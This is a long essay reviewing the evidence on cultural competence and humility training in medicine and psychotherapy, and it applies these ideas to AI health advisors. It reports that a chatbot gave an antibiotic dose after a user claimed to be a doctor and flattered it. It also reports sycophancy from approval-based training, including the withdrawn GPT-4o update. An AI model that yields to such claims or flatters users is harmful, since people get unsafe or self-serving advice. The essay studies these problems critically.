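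Medical students in Tennessee had already tried something like the fourth. They noticed that poor and minority patients weren't taking their pills after meals as instructed, because the nearest grocery store was more than two hours away. The students started a business that sent refrigerated food trucks into those neighborhoods. Few doctors will do anything so ambitious, and Metzl and Hansen concede that clinicians understandably feel they have little control over drug prices or the length of appointments. But a doctor who knows that the grocery store is far away can at least choose a pill that doesn't have to be taken with food.

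A structural explanation can be a stereotype too. Mrs. Jones may own a car, easily afford her prescriptions and dislike how the pills make her feel. A student who assumed that she was poor because she was Black would repeat the mistake that cultural training was blamed for, but with an assumption about her income instead of her beliefs. The bus stop and the price of the drug, like knowledge about a group, are useful as things to ask about.

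### The objections to humility

One criticism of cultural humility is that nobody can say what it requires. For *Mental Health Providers' Attitudes, Norms, and Beliefs About Cultural Humility*, Bauer, Balaraman and Gilmore (2025) interviewed 16 American providers. The providers mostly liked the idea and thought it built trust with clients, but uncertainty about how to practice it came up repeatedly. They worried about fixating on one cultural trait or making a client feel like a spokesperson for a group, though they had not seen these things happen. Some of their advice was specific, such as one provider's recommendation that a therapist who offends a client admit the mistake, apologize, talk about it and carry on.

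The interviews also suggest that institutions can talk about humility without doing much about it. Providers described agencies that supplied "rote or boilerplate messaging" while keeping their productivity requirements. A therapist with no time between clients has little chance to reflect on them. The researchers interviewed a small group of volunteers and didn't watch them work, so the study can't show how common such agencies are.

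Practitioners may also use humility as an excuse for ignorance. A therapist who asks every client to teach her about their culture can avoid reading about it herself and leave the work to her clients. Tervalon and Murray-García instead wanted practitioners to be humble enough to admit what they didn't know and then "search for and access resources" that would help. Curtis and colleagues likewise want professionals to reduce the unpaid work of explaining culture that falls on patients and on colleagues from minority groups.

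Most of these writers would keep both ideals. The Medical Council of New Zealand dropped its statement on cultural competence when it adopted cultural safety in 2019, but Curtis and colleagues had not intended this. They now describe competence as understanding different worldviews and adjusting one's practice to them, and safety as dealing with power and bias. They admit that the distinction can seem slight. Metzl and Hansen kept the word "competency" because it implies an ability that people can learn, and added humility to their list of competencies.

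I think it's right to keep both cultural competence and cultural humility, but that doesn't answer the charge of vagueness. The best answer is the 1998 public plan with deadlines, because sounding modest isn't enough when a hospital has promised to provide interpreters by June.

### Can a model be humble?

A clinician who misjudges a patient can think about the mistake, talk to a colleague and do better the next day. A deployed language model doesn't do this by itself, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay the same until the developer updates them. If a user says the model has misunderstood her family, it can change its advice for the rest of the conversation, and a memory feature may carry the correction into her next one. But the model will make the same assumption about the next user with a similar background.

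An AI advisor's mistakes also affect more people than a doctor's. A doctor who sees 50 patients a year from group A of the invented example, and assumes they all want relatives in the room, is wrong in 20 cases. An AI advisor that assumes the same about a million users from that group is wrong in 400,000. A patient can get a useful second opinion because doctors make different mistakes from one another, but someone who asks the same model again, even through a different app, will probably get the same mistake.

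Scale also helps with corrections, because a developer can fix a bad assumption for everyone at once, which no hospital can do with its staff. The developer can also look for bias across thousands of conversations, as Kantharuban and colleagues did.

Modest phrasing does none of this. An advisor could begin every answer with "I may be wrong about your family" and then help the daughter hide her father's diagnosis, just as it would have without those words. A better test is to correct the advisor and see whether its advice changes. Some of the small models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested would have done badly, because their answers still reflected a stereotype after the user had named a different group.

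A model that passes such a test meets one part of the 1998 definition of cultural humility, because the user can overrule it. The other parts are commitments to lifelong self-criticism and to partnership with communities. These require someone who can learn from past mistakes and keep a promise, so for an AI advisor the developer has to take them on.

### What "culturally self-aware" models measure

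Some researchers have tried to build self-correction into the model. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for "culturally self-aware" language models. The system separates the task in a text from obvious cultural cues, such as idioms and honorifics, and from subtler ones, such as tone and indirectness. It combines the cues into a numerical representation of a cultural identity and uses this to write itself a prompt. For a hierarchical culture, the prompt might call for deference. After drafting an answer, the system estimates which cultural identity the answer reflects. If that identity is too far from the one it started with, the system revises the starting identity and tries again.

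This loop checks one of the system's estimates against another, without input from the user. If CALM wrongly classifies a user as coming from a hierarchical culture and answers deferentially, the answer passes because the two estimates match.

The tests don't involve advising anyone either. The table gives CALM's main results, in percent, with one of the comparison models for each test.

| Test | CALM | Comparison |
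|---|---|---|
| Telling true statements about cultures from false ones (F1, which combines precision and recall) | 89.1 | GPT-4: 93.1 |
| Telling apart values expressed across languages and cultures (accuracy of first guess) | 23.0 | UniVaR: 18.7 |
| Recognizing hate speech as people in five countries judged it (accuracy) | 83.7 | GPT-4: 78.2 |
| Recognizing social stereotypes (average F1 across categories) | 85.3 | BERT: 82.8 |

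Without the self-correcting loop, the score on cultural statements fell from 89.1 to 85.3, so the loop seems to help with questions that have fixed answers. But a model could recognize every stereotype in a dataset and still apply one to the person it is advising.

### Who writes the rules and who tests them

If humility is a quality of the developer, outsiders can judge it by what the developer does. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the rules they want their models to follow, so people can at least object to those rules. But the companies decide what the rules say, and a user in Peru who thinks the rules are wrong about family life has no vote on them.

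Testing can leave users out as well, as in CCBench, where a model both played the users and graded the answers. Results can also depend on the form of the test. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) had GPT-4o answer 72 survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. Its answers for China scored 0.60 for similarity to those of real respondents when it gave only the number of an option, and 0.68 when it reasoned first. The improvement was smaller for the other countries, and the margins of error overlapped for all four. When the model instead wrote things like editorials and social media posts, 29% to 40% of its responses took no clear side.

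Bravansky and colleagues conclude that alignment should run in both directions, with users helping to shape how a system expresses values. Their experiment supports a narrower point, that a model's answers to a multiple-choice survey are a poor guide to what it will write for someone. The researchers varied the prompts themselves, and no users took part.

### What participants in Latin America wanted

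*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight workshops in Peru, Argentina and Britain, in which 108 people took part. Some were health workers or AI specialists, and others were local residents or Latin American migrants. Participants looked at simple drawings of people talking and made up stories about what was happening, which let them draw on their own experience without revealing it. The researchers waited until the second half of the day to introduce a chatbot and ask what such a tool should and shouldn't do.

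The researchers wanted to find where a health chatbot might misread Latin American culture, but the stories they heard were often about money, transport, crime and empty pharmacies. A woman in Lima said that clinic staff won't see older people who come alone, and ask them why their children aren't with them. If an AI advisor told an elderly man to go to the clinic tomorrow, he could go alone and be turned away, whatever he believes about family. Peters and colleagues give their own example of a chatbot recommending an electric air filter to someone with asthma whose windows have no glass and whose power often fails. The user would find this culturally tone-deaf, even though the mistake is about housing and electricity.

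Their conclusion is close to Metzl and Hansen's, and it suggests that an advisor should check whether people can carry out its advice. Some participants insisted that a chatbot should never pretend to be human, exploit patients' data, diagnose or prescribe. One professional in Córdoba got around the chatbot's safeguards by telling it that he was a doctor and flattering it, and it named an antibiotic and a dose.

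Peters and colleagues end by asking what a chatbot based on "humility and tolerance rather than cultural mirroring" would be like. Such a chatbot would learn about users by talking with them instead of imitating their culture. The workshops didn't test one. Participants used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, and it played characters from their stories, so they were mostly not judging an advisor.

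### Taking part and having a say

Two other studies from 2025, the chatbot trial in Rajasthan and Xie and colleagues' test of replies to caregivers, came closer to having communities judge an advisor. But in all three projects the researchers decided what to do with the answers. None gave participants the power to make a company change a product, which the 1998 idea of partnership seems to require.

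Giving communities that power raises the question of who speaks for them. Peters and colleagues recruited partly through community health workers and personal contacts, and they held the workshops in Peru and Argentina in Spanish, although Peru has 48 Indigenous languages. In Huancayo, in the Andes, a participant described young wives who move in with their husbands' families, where the older generation sees no need to give birth in a health center. A panel of those mothers-in-law would give a developer very different instructions than their daughters-in-law would. A developer should hear from both groups, but neither should decide what the advisor tells a pregnant woman about the risks or make her choice for her.

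Users can also have a say through complaints, which don't depend on anyone being chosen for a panel. A thumbs-down button is a weak form of complaint because it records that a user disliked an answer, but not the reason, such as that the answer assumed she would obey her in-laws. Averages can also hide problems that affect small groups. If a group makes up 1% of users and an answer offends half of them, overall disapproval rises by only half a percentage point, which a developer that watched only the total could easily miss.

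A better system would let users report what the advisor had wrongly assumed, and people who know the setting would read a sample of these reports. The developer would then publish what it changed and when. It should also look for problems that nobody reports. Curtis and colleagues want doctors to do this by comparing their results across ethnic groups. Developers often don't know a user's ethnicity and shouldn't guess it, but they could ask volunteers to share their backgrounds along with their conversations.

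Someone outside the company also needs the power to require changes. A panel that a developer appoints can give good advice, but the developer can ignore or dissolve it. A regulator is harder to ignore, though the dispute over New Zealand's Nursing Council shows that a government can replace the people who run one. Publishing complaints and test results would give some protection in either case, because users, journalists and researchers could still see which problems a developer had not fixed.

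## Whether cultural competence and humility improve results

Publishing test results helps users only if the tests measure whether people are better off. Evaluations of cultural training have mostly measured what trainees think they learned. Trials of adapted psychotherapy and of the Cultural Formulation Interview did follow patients, but they tested a treatment and a set of questions, so they can't show whether patients do better with a practitioner who has trained in cultural competence or whom clients consider humble.

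### Training for doctors and nurses

Truong, Paradies and Priest (2014), in *Interventions to improve cultural competency in healthcare*, gathered 19 reviews published between 2000 and 2012. Six of the eight reviews of programs for practitioners found some improvement in knowledge, attitudes or skills. Seven of the nine reviews that looked at patients found some improvement in their outcomes. But four of those seven covered only programs for patients, such as diabetes classes suited to their language and beliefs, so they don't show whether training practitioners helps patients. One of the other reviews found seven studies that measured training's effects on patients, which ranged from none to moderate. Another found three studies that measured clients' satisfaction, which rose in only one.

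The evidence was little better four years later. Jongen, McCalman and Bainbridge (2018), in *Health workforce cultural competency interventions*, found 16 studies of programs for health workers in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They rated ten weak, four moderate and two strong. Nine studies reported gains in knowledge and seven in skills. Only two measured patients' health. According to the review's text, neither found a significant improvement. However, one of the review's tables lists a drop in blood sugar in one of the two, a study the reviewers rated weak.

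Trainees reported many of the gains in knowledge and skill themselves. In one randomized trial with 122 family medicine residents, a one-hour online course raised the average score on a cultural competence self-assessment from about 84 to 192, while the control group's score stayed the same. The researchers had put together the self-assessment for the study. The course may well have taught residents which answers earn high scores, but it probably didn't change their treatment of patients nearly as much as the scores suggest.

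These studies also don't settle whether to teach practitioners about particular groups or teach them to ask. Six programs taught about particular groups, such as Aboriginal Australians or Latinos, and five taught general skills, such as asking for a patient's explanatory model. Researchers reported improvements from both kinds, but measured them in such different ways that Jongen and colleagues could not tell which worked better.

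Only one of the 16 studies found that patients' experience of care improved. In that study, Spanish-speaking parents at a teaching hospital were more satisfied with an interpreter in the room than with one on the telephone, and most satisfied when the interpreter in the room also taught the residents about language and culture. The researchers compared these parents with families from an earlier period, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the improvement.

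### Fifty-three physicians and their patients

Thom, Tirado and colleagues (2006), in *Development and evaluation of a cultural competency training curriculum*, measured the effects of training physicians, including the effects on their patients' blood pressure. They recruited 53 primary care physicians at four sites in northern California and 429 of their patients who had diabetes, high blood pressure or both. Patients reported how often their physician did 13 things the researchers considered important in culturally competent care, and every physician received a summary of these reports. Physicians at two randomly chosen sites also had 4.5 hours of training on health beliefs in several ethnic groups, ways of asking patients what they think caused their illness, and work with interpreters and families. The table shows the average changes after six months.

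| Outcome | Training and feedback | Feedback only |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's culturally competent behavior, as patients reported it (0–100) | +3.7 | +1.8 |
| Trust in the physician (0–100) | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Satisfaction (0–100) | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Weight | −2.5 lb | −0.7 lb |
| Systolic blood pressure | +1.7 mm Hg | +0.1 mm Hg |
| Glycosylated hemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over recent months | +0.02 points | +0.07 points |

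None of these differences was statistically significant. The physicians rated the training 4.55 out of 5 for relevance to their practice and 4.45 for having improved their communication with patients, but their patients apparently noticed no improvement.

Training may still be useful despite this result. The course was short, and patients saw their physician only 2.8 times on average during the study. The researchers had planned for 175 patients in each group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but only 320 patients in total completed all the surveys. With two sites in each group, an ordinary difference between clinics could also have hidden an effect. The study had the least information about the patients whom such training is supposed to help most. English was not the main language of 54% of nonrespondents, compared with 32% of respondents.

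### When the control group improves too

A newer trial shows how a study without a control group can mislead. Some Australian general practices had tried a "cultural respect" program consisting of a half-day workshop, a toolkit and a cultural mentor. In an early study of ten practices, which had no control group, the average staff score on a questionnaire about working across cultures rose from 74.8 to 89.8. Liaw, Wade and colleagues then tested the program by randomly assigning clinics to it (*Cultural respect in general practice*, 2019).

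*Why cultural respect programs aren't working*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a cultural respect program made no measurable difference to the cultural competency of staff after a year in 56 clinics. *Cultural respect program shows little immediate impact on patient outcomes*, from UNSW, one of the universities that ran the program, reports no gain in health checks either. The researchers told the Medical Journal of Australia that they were encouraged because the trends "within each group were positive", but one of those groups did not have the program. If its clinics also improved, the change was happening anyway, and a before-and-after study, like many of the favorable studies in this field, would have made it look like an effect of the program.

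Gains can also fade. Nikitara, Mba and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Cultural Competence in Diabetes Care*, reviewed 15 studies, of which eight tested training and only one was a randomized trial. All eight reported better attitudes or higher self-rated competence at first. Dietitians' scores for competence in consultations rose from 60% to 80% after a tailored course, but some of the course's gains had shrunk two months later. In another program, attitudes toward cultural safety improved right after training, then fell below their starting level.

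The review doesn't establish why. One possibility is that trainees return to workplaces where they can't use what they learned. For example, a nurse who has learned to ask about a patient's explanatory model may not have time to listen to the answer. In a survey of 279 diabetes professionals, 58% scored well on openness and awareness, but only 6% reported strong employer support for working across cultures.

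A few of the diabetes programs did report benefits for patients. Migrant women trusted public health nurses more, and were more satisfied with them, if the nurses had completed a four-week program. After pharmacists led a course for other staff, average glycosylated hemoglobin among Asian patients fell from 6.9 to 6.7, and from 8.0 to 7.65 among those whose diabetes had been poorly controlled. The second drop is hard to interpret because patients chosen for unusually high readings tend to have lower ones next time, even if the course had no effect.

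### Therapists whom clients rate highly

Research on therapists mostly examines whether clients improve more with therapists they consider competent or humble, rather than the effects of training. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) pooled 18 studies, covering 20 separate samples, in which clients rated their therapist's multicultural competence. The ratings correlated with improvement at 0.29, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They correlated much more strongly, at 0.75, with measures of how the therapy itself was going, such as the working alliance and satisfaction.

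Ratings of humility showed a similar pattern. *The effects of cultural humility on therapeutic alliance and psychotherapy outcomes* (2024) pooled 13 studies and found correlations of 0.66 with the therapeutic alliance and 0.39 with outcomes. Scott (2022), in *The Association of Psychotherapist Cultural Humility and Client Experiences*, also found a correlation of 0.39 across eight studies that measured clients' experiences or outcomes.

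The higher figure for humility (0.39, against 0.29 for competence) does not establish that humility is better, because the figures come from different studies and unpublished results can change such averages a great deal. In the 2015 analysis, the average correlation was 0.67 in published studies and 0.28 in unpublished dissertations, so a reader who saw only the journals would have had much too favorable a picture.

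The higher figure is also suspicious because a correlation of 0.39 would mean that cultural humility accounts for about 15% of the variation in clients' outcomes. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate that a therapist's general competence accounts for less than 1%. It would be surprising if humility about culture mattered at least fifteen times as much as skill at therapy. The high correlation more likely comes from the way researchers measure humility.

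### The Cultural Humility Scale

Most of these studies use a questionnaire from Hook, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Cultural humility*. Clients first name up to three parts of their cultural background and rate how important each one is. This part of the scale follows the idea of letting people say what culture means to them. Morales (2019), in *Cultural Humility, Therapuetic Relationship, and Outcome*, points out that an African American lesbian can name her sexuality as the identity that matters most, where a researcher might have assumed it was her race. Clients then rate how the therapist behaves toward that background. Some items are about respect and openness, and others are about acting superior or making assumptions.

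The scale seems to respond to what therapists do. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in which therapists watched a role-played session. In one version, the therapist on screen made several slighting remarks related to the client's identity, and those who saw it rated that therapist as less humble. (They noticed the slights only about half the time, which is worrying in itself.)

But the scale leaves out the self-criticism that Tervalon and Murray-García put first, because a client can't see whether a therapist examines her own biases. Davis and colleagues and Morales both acknowledge that the scale covers only the humility other people can observe. A polite therapist who lacks self-knowledge could therefore score very well.

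### Why the correlations don't show that humility helps

In most of these studies, the same client rates both the therapist's humility and their own improvement, often at the same time and from memory. For one sample in the 2013 paper, researchers recruited 120 Black participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them to recall a past therapist. Someone who remembers that therapist fondly will probably rate both the therapist's humility and their own improvement highly.

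Clients' general goodwill toward their therapist could produce the published correlations even if humility had no effect on the alliance or on improvement. Suppose this goodwill correlates at 0.8 with the humility rating, 0.83 with the alliance rating and 0.49 with reported improvement, and nothing else connects the three. Humility would then correlate at 0.66 (0.8 × 0.83) with the alliance and 0.39 (0.8 × 0.49) with improvement, which are the figures from the 2024 meta-analysis.

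Hook and colleagues also reported that the link between humility and improvement ran through the alliance, which suggests that humility strengthened the alliance and the alliance then helped the client. The invented numbers would produce the same pattern, even though goodwill accounts for the entire correlation between humility and improvement in them. Holding the alliance constant statistically would lower that correlation from 0.39 to about 0.18.

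The humility and alliance questionnaires also overlap, so a high correlation between them is partly due to similar wording. A standard alliance questionnaire that Morales reprints asks clients whether they and the therapist "respect each other" and whether the therapist appreciates them. This is nearly the same as asking whether the therapist respects the client's background, which the humility questionnaire does.

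Causation could also run the other way. A client whose depression has lifted may decide, because she feels better, that her therapist understood her family all along.

### Studies that separate the therapist from the client

Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing several clients of the same therapist. If humility or competence is a quality of the therapist that helps people, therapists with higher average ratings should have clients who improve more on average. Dillon, Odera and colleagues tested this for competence in *A Dyadic Study of Multicultural Counseling Competence*, with 133 clients of color and 24 counselors at a university counseling center. Counselors with higher average ratings did not have better results. But among clients of the same counselor, those who rated the counselor more highly reported more improvement.

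One would expect that if much of the correlation came from the client doing the rating, or if a counselor worked well with some clients and badly with others. Dillon and colleagues allow for both explanations. Differences between counselors accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in clients' ratings, so a single client's rating is a poor guide to how the next client will rate the same counselor.

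The counselors' ratings of themselves also showed no clear relationship to their clients' average ratings. The correlation was 0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 counselors, but several earlier studies had also found no relationship. This casts doubt on most research on training, which relies on practitioners to report how competent they have become.

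A much larger study, *A longitudinal assessment of therapist multicultural competence process and outcome* (Pace, 2018), found an even weaker relationship between client-rated competence and outcomes. It used repeated ratings from 1,458 clients of 35 therapists, and the relationship was close to zero. Clients' ratings of the alliance and their satisfaction did predict outcomes, so their opinions were informative, but their ratings of multicultural competence added little.

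The results for humility are more mixed. Davis and colleagues report that in the study of missed cultural opportunities, therapists whose clients rated them as humbler on average did have better results, though the clients were again reporting in retrospect. In another study they describe, some therapists seemed less at ease with the cultural identities of minority clients than with those of white clients, and this difference predicted a racial gap in how many clients quit after the first session. This is better evidence that a therapist's manner has consequences, because it measures clients' behavior rather than their opinions.

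Morales followed clients from one session to the next and found that higher ratings of the therapist's humility in a given session were associated with a stronger alliance. But *Cultural Humility and Outcome Rating Scale* (2023), a study with a similar design, found that outcome scores were poorer for sessions in which clients thought the therapist was humbler than usual. This doesn't show that humility is harmful, because a client who has had a terrible week may bring up more painful things, and the therapist may listen more carefully as a result.

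Morales also tested whether humility about an identity matters more when that identity is important to the client, as it should if culture is what makes humility work. Only one of her six tests supported this. Her sample of 79 clients was small, but it's also possible that the scale mostly measures ordinary respect, which clients want whether or not the conversation is about culture.

Experience alone doesn't seem to give therapists the lifelong commitment to self-criticism that cultural humility calls for. Coneys, Toomey and colleagues (2025), in *Do therapists become more culturally humble with experience?*, followed 21 therapists at a university counseling center for four years and used humility ratings from 1,640 clients. Clients' first ratings and average ratings both fell slightly as therapists gained experience, measured by time and by number of cases. With so few therapists, the decline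 could reflect changes in who came to the center or in what students expected of a therapist.

### Flattery and user ratings

Developers of AI advisors depend on ratings even more than therapy researchers do, because they use ratings to train the product. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree with them.

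There is good evidence that users prefer flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. People who received flattering replies became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Newer models may flatter less than the ones in the study, but a developer that trains on users' approval will still reward flattery.

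OpenAI had already run into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become far too agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

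Flattery is especially hard to detect in advice about culture because it looks so much like respect. If the woman whose father doesn't know he has pancreatic cancer is inclined to keep it from him, an advisor could praise her family's tradition of protecting the sick and help her put off his questions. If she is inclined to tell him, the advisor could praise her for breaking with tradition. She would probably give either answer a thumbs-up, though neither takes account of what her father wants, and he can't rate the answer because he will never see the conversation.

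An advisor that agreed with her would probably do well on the Cultural Humility Scale too, because it would show interest in her background and never act superior. One that asked what her father had said about his own health might annoy her, because the question implies that her view isn't enough. A therapist needs to make at least some effort to sound interested in a client for a whole hour, but a model can produce a respectful sentence about anyone's heritage without using anything the person said.

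A developer also can't avoid the problem by having the model judge itself, as GPT-5.2 did in CCBench. Therapists' ratings of their own competence don't match their clients' ratings, and a model's ratings of itself may not match its users' ratings either.

The researchers who ran the trial with health workers in Rajasthan knew which answers were wrong, so they could separate liking an advisor from being helped by it. With most personal advice, nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong, so researchers have to follow up later to see what happened to people.

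### A trial that would separate respect from help

A fair test would assign users at random to different ways of handling culture, and measure both how they felt and how they fared. Medicines are a good place to begin, since researchers can check the results. Suppose researchers recruited adults in several countries whose doctors had just prescribed a daily pill for high blood pressure, and gave each of them one of four versions of the same AI advisor:

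- **Assuming.** The advisor knows the user's country and language and suits its advice to what is common there.
- **Asking.** The advisor asks one question about the user's own routine, such as whether there are hours or days when she doesn't eat, and uses the answer.
- **Default.** The advisor gives everyone the same answer.
- **Asking without using the answer.** The advisor asks the same question and then gives the default answer.

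The fourth version is included because being asked a question can make people feel respected even if their answer doesn't change the advice. Comparing the second and fourth versions would show the effect of using the answer, and comparing the fourth and third would show the effect of just being asked. The researchers would have to exclude anyone for whom the default advice would be unsafe.

Right after the conversation, users would say how respected they felt and whether they would use the advisor again. Three months later, the researchers would check pharmacy records for refills, and a nurse who didn't know which version each person had used would measure their blood pressure. If users of the second and fourth versions felt equally respected, but users of the second had lower blood pressure, a developer would know that how respected users feel is a poor training target.

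The version of the advisor that makes assumptions might do well on average but badly for the people whom assumptions hurt most, those who don't do what is usual in their country. To check this, the researchers would ask everyone to fill in a questionnaire about their habits and customs before the conversation. The advisor would never see the answers, but the researchers could use them to look at these users' results separately.

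The trial would need to be fairly large. By the usual formula, it would need about 390 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 1,570 for four groups. The same formula gives the 175 patients per group that Thom and colleagues planned for. If 40% of users depart from the local custom, detecting the same difference among them alone would take about 980 users per group, or nearly 4,000 in total, and more after allowing for several comparisons. Clinics could not recruit nearly that many people to test the cultural interview, but a company with millions of users could.

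The researchers would also have to count everyone they assigned, including users who quit after the first sentence. Dillon and colleagues included only clients who completed the assessments at both intake and the fourth session, so their results would leave out a client who took offense at her counselor in the first session and never came back.

Advice on family and moral questions has no outcome measure as objective as blood pressure. Researchers could ask users six months later what they did and whether they regret it, but that isn't enough, since flattery may make people more certain that they were right. Also asking someone else the decision affected, such as a brother who ended up caring for their father, would give a better measure. Sometimes contacting that person would reveal what the user had asked about, so the researchers would have only the user's side.
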